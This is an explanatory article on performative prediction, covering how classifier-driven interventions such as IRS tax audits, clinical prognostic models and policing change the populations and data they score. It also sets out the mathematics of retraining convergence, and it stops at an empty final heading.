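# AI classifiers whose interventions change the people they classify

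## What it means for a classifier to change its population

A classifier is a rule or model that assigns people or places to classes, often using a score. Tax agencies use classifiers to choose which returns to audit, and hospitals use them to choose whom to treat. Police forces have used them to decide where to patrol, and armed forces to decide what to bomb. The intervention is what the institution does because of the output. An intervention can change the people it falls on, and it usually changes what officials know about them, so the data for the next round of scoring may differ from the data the classifier started with. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction's causal influence on the thing it predicts "performativity", and a branch of machine-learning theory now models that influence mathematically.

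One example is the US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a wage subsidy for low-income workers. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), most of them IRS or Treasury staff who could see the agency's secret selection criteria, describe the process in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*. Software compares each return that claims children for the credit with outside records and the taxpayer's earlier filings. Returns with signs of a problem get a risk score, which FedScoop reports comes from a machine-learning model. The IRS relies heavily on this score when choosing whom to audit. It audits by letter, asking for proof such as a birth certificate or school records within 30 days, and holds the refund in the meantime. If the taxpayer hasn't replied after several notices, the IRS disallows the credit.

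In slightly more than half of the audits in the study, the letter never arrived or nobody answered it. A year later, the people the IRS had audited were about 30 percentage points less likely to claim the credit than similar people it had scored but not audited. Many had stopped filing tax returns.

A classifier's interventions also produce new records, which can influence whom it selects next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that an audit closed for lack of a reply counts as a "change", just like an audit in which an examiner confirmed an error. The IRS division in charge uses past results to plan its next audits, so it could select the kinds of return whose filers tend not to answer letters, whether or not those filers broke any rule. GAO described this as a risk and did not show that it had happened.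 The feedback it described also passes through an audit plan that staff draw up partly by hand, so it can occur without any model retraining itself. Some of the risk scores in the selection program had not been updated since 2001.

### Behaviour, records and membership

An intervention may change how people behave. It may also change the records of their behaviour while the behaviour stays the same, or change who is in the population as some people leave and others join. All three happened in the tax audits, where it can be hard to separate changes in behaviour from changes in records. US employers report wages to the IRS on a form called the W-2, whether or not the worker files a return. In the year after an audit, the share of people with a W-2 fell by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, which looks like a small real drop in employment. The share who reported wages on their own returns fell much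 further, by 5 points among the self-employed and 15 among wage earners. Part of that gap must be a change in records, because people who stop filing report no wages however much they earn. Beyond that, Guyton and colleagues generally could not tell whether people were working less or just reporting less.

People both left and joined the pool of claimants. Audited people dropped out, but the children on their returns became 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to appear on someone else's return, and some of those other taxpayers then received the credit. The people with the highest estimated chance of an audit were the most likely to keep claiming afterwards, so the remaining pool leaned towards those the system already rated as risky. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a more familiar example. Voice assistants understand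 non-native speakers less well, so some of those speakers stop using the product. The next version then learns mostly from the native speakers who stayed, even though no one's accent has changed and no individual recording is wrong.

Changes caused by a classifier have to be distinguished from drift that would have happened anyway. Populations age, treatments improve, and offices change how they measure and record data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* treats such changes as a normal reason for medical models to go out of date. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call changes from outside exogenous and changes that come from using the model endogenous. Telling which kind an actual change is requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model.

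The tax study shows how much the comparison matters. Everyone in the sample claimed the credit in the year of the score. A year later, only about 65% of the people the IRS had not audited still claimed it, perhaps because children had grown too old to qualify. Among those it had audited, roughly 35% did. An analyst who looked only at the audited group would have seen claims fall by some 65 points and attributed the whole drop to the audits, which caused less than half of it. Guyton and colleagues could make this comparison because selection for audit is partly accidental. Of two returns with similar scores, one might be audited and the other not, depending, for instance, on how many returns came in at that point in the season. Their sample leaves out the very highest scores, which almost always lead to an audit, so they could not make the same comparison for the people the system rates most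 suspicious.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it helps to bring about what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that shows a video prominently because its model predicts a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A prediction is self-defeating (some writers say self-negating) if it helps to prevent what it predicts. Their example is a traffic service that predicts a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

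A score can cause the outcome it predicts or help prevent it, depending on the action that follows. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, and, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, the extra cost can cause the default. If the bank offered an easier repayment plan instead, it might prevent one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes both effects in hospitals, using illustrations rather than case reports. In one, a model warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. In the other, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a survival chance below 10%, the cut-off for a scarce form of life support. Those patients go without it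 and die, and a retrained model rates later patients like them even lower. Neither effect requires a mistake in the original model.

A self-fulfilling prediction can be harmless, and the one in the video example may be. The important question is whether the action makes the outcome better or worse for the people concerned, and accuracy figures are a poor guide to that.

### What the base rate does to precision

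The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to the class the institution is looking for, such as tax offenders. Sensitivity is the share of offenders whom the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-offenders whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are offenders. It is the figure officials see in their daily work, because they check the people the classifier flags. In medicine, the base rate is called prevalence and precision is called positive predictive value.

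Precision follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem, which *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* works through for medical tests. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 1% of 100,000 people are offenders, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the 1,000 offenders and 990 of the 99,000 others. About 48% of the 1,890 people it flags are therefore offenders. The intervention could then change the 1% base rate while the classifier stays the same.

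| Base rate | Offenders | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (at the start) | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.5% (intervention halves it) | 500 | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 2% (intervention doubles it) | 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |

Precision falls under the intervention that prevents half of all offending and rises under the one that creates a thousand new offenders, so a manager who judged the classifier by its precision would be inclined to scrap the first programme and expand the second. Other measures get worse under the second programme. The classifier misses 200 offenders instead of 100, and its accuracy across all 100,000 people falls from 98.9% to 98.8%. But calculating either figure requires knowing which unflagged people offended, and most institutions never find that out.

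Precision can also rise without any rise in offending. Suppose nobody starts or stops offending, but 50,000 innocent people leave the population, just as some taxpayers stop claiming a credit after a frightening letter. The same 1,000 offenders are now 2% of those who remain. The classifier flags 900 of them along with 490 innocent people, and precision is again 65%.

These calculations hold sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, while granting that they can shift with prevalence. An intervention gives a particular reason to expect a shift, because it mostly affects flagged people. Suppose the action deters 500 of the 900 offenders among the original 1,890 flagged people, but they still look the same to the classifier. It keeps flagging them, now wrongly, and precision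 drops to 21%, well below the 31% in the table. If the action instead drives 500 of the 990 wrongly flagged people to offend, precision rises to 74%. Measured precision would also rise to 74% if those 500 people only left a letter unanswered and the office recorded them as offenders.

That last case is close to how the IRS evaluates its selection program. Its main measure is the "no-change rate", the percentage of audits that yield no extra revenue, and a low rate is taken as a sign of good targeting. In the study by Guyton and colleagues, slightly more than 90% of audits ended with the credit fully disallowed. That figure can't be read as precision, because more than half of all the audits involved no exchange with the taxpayer, so many of the disallowances were not confirmed errors. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the rate without the unanswered cases. The IRS agreed, and in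 January 2025 it said it planned to bring three versions of the figure to its review that June. The question also matters for other programs, because the agency now has hundreds of uses for AI and, as Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

Medical statisticians often prefer a less crude measure than precision, the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC does not depend directly on the base rate, but it can still rise when using a model harms patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts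 survival from the speed of tumour growth, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

The same paper also has a result about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. A hospital that reports steady calibration as a success may therefore have a model that had no effect on outcomes. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating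 everyone or no one, so they show what can happen but not how often. They are enough to show that good accuracy after deployment should not be read as evidence of a good effect.

The task is to find out whether the intervention is changing the population, by which path, in which direction, and whether the change feeds back into the model. For the tax audits, only some of this is known. The pool of claimants does change, and much of the change is people leaving. It is harder to say whether the audits reduce cheating, because the data cannot separate fraud from confusion about the rules. According to Pagan and colleagues, an effect on outcomes creates a loop only if someone uses those outcomes again, for instance to retrain or check the model. GAO found a channel through which old audit results reach new audit plans, but it is not yet known how much of the non-response enters the plans this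 way or how far it skews the next selection.

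## Tracing the path from a score back to the next data

To find out whether a classifier is changing its own data, an analyst has to follow a score from the person it falls on to the next dataset. The work starts with four lists, none of which needs any statistics:

1. The people the institution acts on because of the score.
2. The ways in which those people, and the people around them, could respond.
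3. The recorded variable that each response would alter.
4. The route, if there is one, by which that variable gets back to the model or to the staff who plan the next round.

For the tax audits, the lists would show the path from unanswered letters back through the audit plan. People who stop filing have no return for the software to score the next year, and if someone else claims their children, that claim appears as a new case.

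### Five points of entry

Pagan and colleagues provide a useful checklist for the last two lists. They split an automated decision into stages and name a feedback loop after each stage that the decision can affect. A person enters the pool of people to be scored (the sampling loop). That person has characteristics that matter for the decision, such as the ability to repay a loan (the individual loop). The institution can't see these directly, so it relies on measured features such as a credit score (the feature loop) and later on an outcome such as repayment (the outcome loop). It then builds or checks its model on the collected cases (the model loop).

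The model loop arises when the institution learns the truth only about the people it selected. For example, an employer finds out how well its recruits perform but never hears about the applicants it turned away. The loop can occur even if nobody reacts to the classifier, but it would not occur if the institution received the same information whatever it decided.

Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 24 papers and could classify every example. Several loops can run at once, and in lending all five can. The scheme can't be used to tell which loops are present in a given case, because that depends on what the decision causes. Not every loop is harmful. In one of their simulations, a recommender system initially underestimated how much one group of users liked an item, and the feature loop gradually corrected the error because each new click supplied accurate information.

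### How people respond

| Response | What happens | Likely change in the records | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The institution jails, expels or kills people, or drives them away | Fewer people to score, and no later data on those who have gone | Sample |
| Deterrence | People give up the targeted behaviour | Fewer incidents | Person |
| Displacement | The behaviour, or the people, move to another place, time or form | Fewer incidents where officials look, and more elsewhere if anyone records them | Person, or sample if people move |
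| Backlash | People join or support what the intervention was meant to reduce | More incidents, perhaps much later | Person |
| Evasion | People change what the classifier measures and carry on as before | Different features, same behaviour | Features |
| Lost reporting | Victims and witnesses stop coming forward | Fewer reported incidents, same behaviour | Outcome |

Removal can reshape a population quickly when newcomers resemble those who stayed. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. Users left if they got no recommendation, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The group with less interest in the item started slightly larger, with 504 users, but shrank to 89 over 10,000 steps.

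Removal and deterrence both lower the number of incidents, so the total isn't enough to distinguish them. An institution can remove only the people it acts on, but deterrence can also affect people the institution never flagged.

Displacement can be mistaken for a drop in the total number of incidents. Pagan and colleagues describe a model in which an agency has too few inspectors to cover every site. Incidents fall at each inspected site in proportion to the inspections there, and rise at sites with none. Offenders could have moved to the uninspected sites, or offenders already there might have noticed that nobody was watching. In both cases, an agency that counted incidents only at the inspected sites would report the same success, even if the total had not changed.

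To find backlash, an institution often has to look at people it never acted on, such as the relatives or neighbours of someone it wrongly arrested. They may have had low scores because their pasts did not resemble those of the offenders in the training data. If some later join a gang or an armed group, they will look like cases the classifier missed, and nothing in the data will connect them to the arrest.

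A drop in reporting can completely hide a backlash. Suppose 100 crimes occur in a district and victims report half of them. An aggressive operation then pushes crime up to 110 but makes victims warier of the police, so they report only 40%. The police now receive 44 reports instead of 50, so their records show a 12% fall in crime. A model trained on those reports would also lower the district's score.

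### Evasion, and an experiment in Kenya

When people learn what a classifier rewards, some change the underlying behaviour and others change only the measurement. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a college that publishes its admission rule. A student might respond by becoming better prepared for college, or only by practising for the entrance test, which changes just the measurement. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026) imagine a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. People may also want the classifier to flag them. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge because "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care.

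Sometimes people change only their answer on a form. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported ownership by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

The same three researchers tested evasion directly in a field experiment in Nairobi, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). Lenders in Kenya already used phone records to decide who could borrow, so borrowers had reason to study the rules. At the time, 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender approved loans, then took $30,000 from it in a day.

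Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. The app ran on 1,557 volunteers' phones and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Each week the researchers randomly assigned every participant a payment rule. In control weeks, payment did not depend on behaviour. In other weeks, participants earned money for one action, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In the last phase, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having, for example, a high income. Some participants saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula and sliders that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

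The researchers used the simple rules to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In their model, a person keeps adjusting until the effort of one more text or call equals its reward. If the reward per action is *β* and the cost parameter is *c*, behaviour shifts by *β*/*c*. The online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) puts *c* at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so the same reward shifts texting about 14 times as much as calling. People who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour.

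The researchers then built two kinds of rule. For the standard kind, they assumed that people would go on using their phones as they had in the control weeks. For the "strategy-robust" kind, they allowed for the expected changes, which put less weight on behaviour that was easy to fake. In the appendix's version of the income rule, the standard method deducted about half a shilling for each text sent, while the robust method deducted a tenth of a shilling. The weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake, fell only from 0.66 to 0.53 shillings.

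Showing people the formula worsened the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). But for the income rule, the researchers' model predicted that the robust version would do very slightly worse than the standard one if both stayed secret.

This is good evidence that people will change their features for money once they know the rule, because participants were randomly assigned the rule they saw. The exact percentages may not carry over to lending or policing. The researchers invited participants to beat the app and sent them the formula, which police do not do for criminals. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. The experiment measured lost accuracy, not what happens to people whom a real lender misjudges.

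Lenders often respond to evasion by retraining, which trains the model on the altered features. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 after the simulated people responded to it. With repeated retraining, the rule was still swinging between two versions after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had a much higher training error, 7.3, but its error in use was 6.9.

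### Label circularity

A label is what the data record as the truth about a case, such as "repaid" or "committed fraud". Label circularity occurs when the classifier's output, or the action taken on it, helps decide the label. In Pagan and colleagues' scheme, this circularity enters at the outcome.

An intervention can distort the next data mildly or severely. When a borrower defaults because the bank raised the interest rate, the label is correct, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what would have happened at the normal rate. An unanswered audit letter is worse, because the tax office may record an error that the taxpayer never made. A similar problem arises if officials count people killed in an air strike as militants because they were in the target area. One test is to ask how a wrongly flagged person could show up in the data as a mistake. If they couldn't, the measured precision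 doesn't show how accurate the classifier is.

Doctors faced this problem long before they had machine learning. If they judge treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient usually dies, and the death seems to confirm the judgement. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, where the patient would otherwise have lived, from "operative" ones, where the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how the death came about. The two cases are very different morally, but they look the same in the hospital's data, so doctors can't use that data to learn how often they were wrong.

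*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Reducing the weight would help, but it leaves less data to learn from and requires the hospital to have recorded which decisions the model influenced. Patients treated despite a poor prediction are unlikely to be typical, since a doctor probably saw some reason for hope, and there will be fewer of them the more closely doctors follow the model.

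### How a model can stay accurate while patients die

A harmful policy can raise a model's AUC even when every label is correct, as in the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues. Their example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. A hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. A model trained on these patients correctly predicts better survival for slow-growing tumours. The hospital then stops treating fast-growing tumours, the only ones radiotherapy was helping, and the number of patients in that group alive at six months falls from 40 to 20.

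For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better prediction and the share of the dead who were in the group with the worse one. Before the change, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 dead (67%) had fast-growing ones, so the AUC is 0.71. The model looks clearly better even though 20 more people have died.

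The reverse can happen with a good treatment. Suppose 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a new drug given to the high-risk group cuts its heart attacks from 30 to 15. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw the model, even though using it to guide treatment had prevented 15 heart attacks.

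In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in some cases, even without extreme treatment effects. High accuracy on past patients did not protect patients from harm, because the harm comes from the change in treatment, which past accuracy does not measure.

Someone who knows how the hospital treated patients before can still learn from a change in the AUC. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, nothing has changed for that group, so a wider gap between the two groups' outcomes must mean that the other patients are doing worse. If it used to treat no one, the same widening means that the newly treated patients are doing better. This inference requires two groups whose relative sizes stay the same, so it fails if the policy also drives patients away. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend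 it only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation.

### How much recruitment cancels the gain

When the aim is to shrink a group, such as a gang or an insurgency, the responses can go into a simple account:

members next period = members now − removed − deterred + recruited

Suppose an institution acts on 200 people with a precision of 60%. It removes 120 members of a group and wrongly acts on 80 other people. Before accounting for deterrence, if each wrongful action leads 1.5 people to join, the group gains 120 recruits and returns to its original size. If each leads two people to join, the group grows by 40 while the institution records 120 removals.

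In general, with precision *p*, the break-even number of recruits per wrongful action is *p*/(1 − *p*). At 90% precision, the institution removes 180 members and acts wrongly against 20 people, so each wrongful action would have to produce 9 recruits to cancel the gain. Raising precision from 60% to 90% multiplies the break-even number by six.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that only wrongful actions produce recruits. A real member also has brothers and friends, who may be just as angry. If actions against members and non-members produce the same number of recruits, the break-even number is *p*.

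| Precision | Members removed | Others hit | Break-even if only wrongful actions recruit | Break-even if every action recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 1.5 per wrongful action | 0.6 per action |
| 75% | 150 | 50 | 3 per wrongful action | 0.75 per action |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 9 per wrongful action | 0.9 per action |

Under the second assumption, better targeting helps much less, and at any precision one recruit per action is enough to make the group grow.

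Other responses also change the break-even number. If the 60% programme deters 40 members as well as removing 120, the number rises from 1.5 to 2 per wrongful action. If the group instead replaces half of the members it loses, the number falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

The best number of people to act on also depends on the recruitment rate. Suppose the institution could raise its cut-off and act on only 40 people, with 90% precision. At 1.5 recruits per wrongful action, this smaller programme shrinks the group by 30, while the larger one leaves its size unchanged. At 0.5 recruits, the larger programme shrinks the group by 80 and the smaller one by 34. The institution's own records rarely contain the recruitment rate, and outside estimates can conflict, as they do for drone strikes in Pakistan.

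Label circularity makes the calculation useless. If the institution counts all 200 people it acted on as members, its recorded precision is 100% and the formula divides by zero. With no wrongful actions recorded, no amount of recruitment could cancel the gain in the calculation.

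## Writing the loop as a mathematical model

Counting removals and recruits covers a single round of action. Over many rounds, as the institution retrains its model on data the model helped to produce, the predictions may settle, swing back and forth or diverge. Economists argued about a version of this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that the tools of economics and statistics could not produce accurate economic forecasts, because publishing a forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so changes the outcome.

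As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 with formal arguments that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Let *p* be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*p*) be the outcome if the forecaster publishes *p*. The forecast is correct when *R*(*p*) = *p*. At least one correct forecast exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

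The proof can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of *R* runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so if *R* is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal at least once.

This shows that a self-consistent forecast exists. It doesn't show how to find one or give any reason to think the outcome is good.

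### Two programmes that settle on the same number

Suppose an agency predicts the share *p* of a district's 1,000 residents who will commit an offence in the next year, and sends more officers the higher the prediction is. Under a backfiring programme, the attention pushes people into offending and the recorded rate is 0.10 + 0.6*p*, while under a preventive programme it deters them and the rate is 0.40 − 0.6*p*. The formulas are invented, and for now we assume the records are accurate. Each year the agency retrains, which here simply means using the latest recorded rate as its next prediction. Starting from 0.40, the predictions are as follows.

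| Year | Backfiring programme | Preventive programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.262 | 0.238 |

Both programmes are heading for 0.25, and the remaining distance shrinks by 40% a year. The backfiring programme approaches it smoothly. The preventive programme overshoots, because a high prediction brings more officers, which lowers the rate. The low rate then leads to a low prediction, fewer officers and a higher rate. A manager could easily mistake these swings for a sign that the preventive programme is the faulty one.

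Once the predictions settle, the agency predicts that 25% of residents will offend, and 250 of the 1,000 do, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated under both programmes. The squared error is the average of (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 for a resident who offends and 0 for one who doesn't, and it is 0.1875 in both districts. A programme with no effect would produce the same figures in a district where 25% of people would offend anyway.

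With no officers (*p* = 0), 100 people would offend in the backfiring programme's district and 400 in the preventive programme's. So the backfiring programme has caused 150 more people to offend and the preventive programme has stopped 150 from offending, but the settled data do not show which programme had which effect.

A change in the prediction would distinguish the two programmes. If the agency raised it from 0.25 to 0.35, the rate would rise to 0.31 under the backfiring programme and fall to 0.19 under the preventive one. The early years in the table contain this information because the prediction was still changing, so an agency that kept only its most recent data would have lost it.

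The predictions settle because the slope, 0.6, is less than 1. Suppose a stronger preventive programme makes the recorded rate 0.55 − 1.2*p*, with a floor of zero. A prediction of 0.25 would still produce a recorded rate of 0.25. But if the agency starts at 0.26, its next predictions are 0.238, 0.264 and 0.233, each further from 0.25 than the last. Eventually it alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 0.55. If an equally strong programme backfires, so that the rate is 1.2*p* − 0.05, predictions that start at 0.26 rise until everyone offends, and predictions that start at 0.24 fall until no one does.

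### The general framework

Real models use many features and many parameters, so one curve isn't enough to describe the response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, which began the research that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed. The paper's central device is the distribution map, a function that takes a model's parameters *θ* (the numbers that training adjusts) and gives *D*(*θ*), the distribution of people's features and outcomes after the institution deploys that model. In the example, *θ* is just the prediction *p*, and *D*(*p*) is a district in which a share *R*(*p*) of residents offend.

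The map's sensitivity, *ε*, measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the parameters. A map is *ε*-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance never moves the data by more than *ε* times that distance. The paper measures movement in the data by the earth mover's distance. If the distributions were piles of soil, this would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting both how much soil moves and how far. In the example, changing the prediction by 0.1 switches 6% of residents between offending and not offending, so *ε* is 0.6 for both programmes. Sensitivity has no sign, so a harmful effect and a helpful one of the same size get the same value.

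The loss, ℓ(*z*; *θ*), is the penalty for using model *θ* on case *z*, such as the squared error. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* from *D*(*θ*)

The same *θ* appears twice, once as the model under evaluation and once as the cause of the data. Two definitions follow from this:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model's deployment produced. Retraining therefore returns the same model.
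- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so that no other model would do better on the data that the other model's own deployment would produce.

An institution can check stability with data it already has, by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it depends on how every other possible model would perform after deployment, and the institution has no data on models it has never deployed.

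### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call the usual practice of retraining on the latest data "repeated risk minimisation". They proved that this retraining converges if the loss meets two conditions and the data do not respond too strongly to the model.

One condition is strong convexity. Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss must curve upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least *γ* everywhere. The other is smoothness. The slope of that bowl must not change by more than *β* times the distance that a data point moves. If the sensitivity satisfies

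*ε* < *γ*/*β*

then there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For squared error in the example, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1 and the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per round, as in the table.

The proof compares what happens after the institution deploys either of two models, *θ* and *φ*. Let *G*(*θ*) be the model that retraining returns after the institution deploys *θ*.

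1. By sensitivity, the two resulting datasets differ by at most *ε* times the distance between *θ* and *φ*.
2. By smoothness, the average slope of the loss at any given point therefore differs between the two datasets by at most *εβ* times that distance.
3. *G*(*φ*) sits at the bottom of the bowl for *φ*'s data, where the slope is zero. So the slope at *G*(*φ*) on *θ*'s data is at most *εβ* times the distance between *θ* and *φ*.
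4. By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least *γ* for each unit of distance from the bottom of the bowl. *G*(*φ*) can't be far from *G*(*θ*), or the slope there would be too steep. The distance between them is at most *εβ*/*γ* times the distance between *θ* and *φ*.

If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together. A standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem, then guarantees a single resting point. (Step 3 assumes that the bottom of the bowl is not at the edge of the allowed range, but the full proof also covers that case.)

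The same paper shows that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Its counterexample for strong convexity uses a linear loss, *βyθ*, with *θ* between −1 and 1 and an outcome *y* equal to *εθ*. The stable model is *θ* = 0. From any other starting point, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data, because the loss is lowest at −1 when the outcome is positive and at 1 when it is negative. An institution can add the missing curvature by penalising large parameters, as many already do for other reasons. Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can change the best model a lot. If *ε* is at or above *γ*/*β*, predictions can diverge, as they did with slopes of 1.2.

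The theorem assumes that the institution sees the whole distribution before each retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report later proofs that the process still converges if the institution updates its model after every new case and the updates get smaller over time.

None of the theorem's conditions concern whether the intervention helps anyone. If a model settles down after several rounds, its developer learns something about how strong the feedback is, but not whether it helps or harms people.

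### Learning the data and steering them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of achieving a low performative risk. An institution can learn, which means fitting the current data better. It can also steer, which means deploying a model that changes the data into something easier to predict. If the current data come from model *φ* and the institution switches to *θ*, then

PR(*θ*) = loss of *θ* on *φ*'s data + (loss of *θ* on its own data − loss of *θ* on *φ*'s data)

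The first term is what ordinary training minimises, and the bracket is the effect of steering.

Suppose the agency with the backfiring programme has settled at 0.25 and switches to a prediction of 0. On the current data, where 25% of residents offend, the squared error rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. But the officers then stay away, offending falls to 10%, and the error drops to 0.10. The agency would never find this improvement by retraining, because it would evaluate every alternative on data collected under the current model.

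| | Backfiring programme | Preventive programme |
|---|---|---|
| Stable prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Offending rate there | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error there | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Error-minimising prediction | 0 | 0.318 |
| Offending rate there | 0.10 | 0.209 |
| Squared error there | 0.100 | 0.177 |

Both error-minimising predictions are wrong on average. The agency predicts no offences under the backfiring programme, but 100 occur, and it predicts 318 under the preventive programme, but 209 occur. An auditor who insisted on calibration would reject both predictions and have the agency return to predicting 0.25.

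In this example, the more accurate prediction also happens to lead to less offending. Squared error is low when nearly everybody has the same outcome, whichever outcome it is. Suppose the rate under the backfiring programme were 0.20 + 0.6*p* instead. Retraining would settle at a prediction of 0.50, with an error of 0.25. The lowest possible error, 0.20, would occur both at a prediction of 0, where 20% of residents would offend, and at a prediction of 1, where 80% would. An agency that cared only about squared error would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

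In that variant, the stable prediction of 0.50 is also the least accurate prediction the agency could make. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that this can happen even with a well-behaved loss, and that the gap between the stable and the optimal model can be arbitrarily large. They also showed that, under a further condition on the map, which the example meets, performative risk is guaranteed to be bowl-shaped only if *ε* is at most *γ*/(2*β*), half the limit for retraining. For squared error in the example, that threshold is 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, retraining reliably converges but may converge on the worst model available. The slope of 0.6 lies in this range. The curve of performative risk is an upside-down bowl under the backfiring programme but still a bowl under the preventive programme, so the sensitivity alone doesn't determine its shape.

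The 2020 paper proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2*Lε*/*γ* of each other, where *L* measures how much the loss can change as a data point moves. For the two programmes this bound is 0.6, which rules out very little because predictions must lie between 0 and 1.

Miller and colleagues suggest finding a better model by first estimating the distribution map, then choosing the model that does best according to the estimate. This is sound advice if the institution can estimate the map, but estimating it requires deploying different models and observing the results. In the example, the institution would have to deliberately move its prediction away from 0.25.

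### Perfect calibration as a goal

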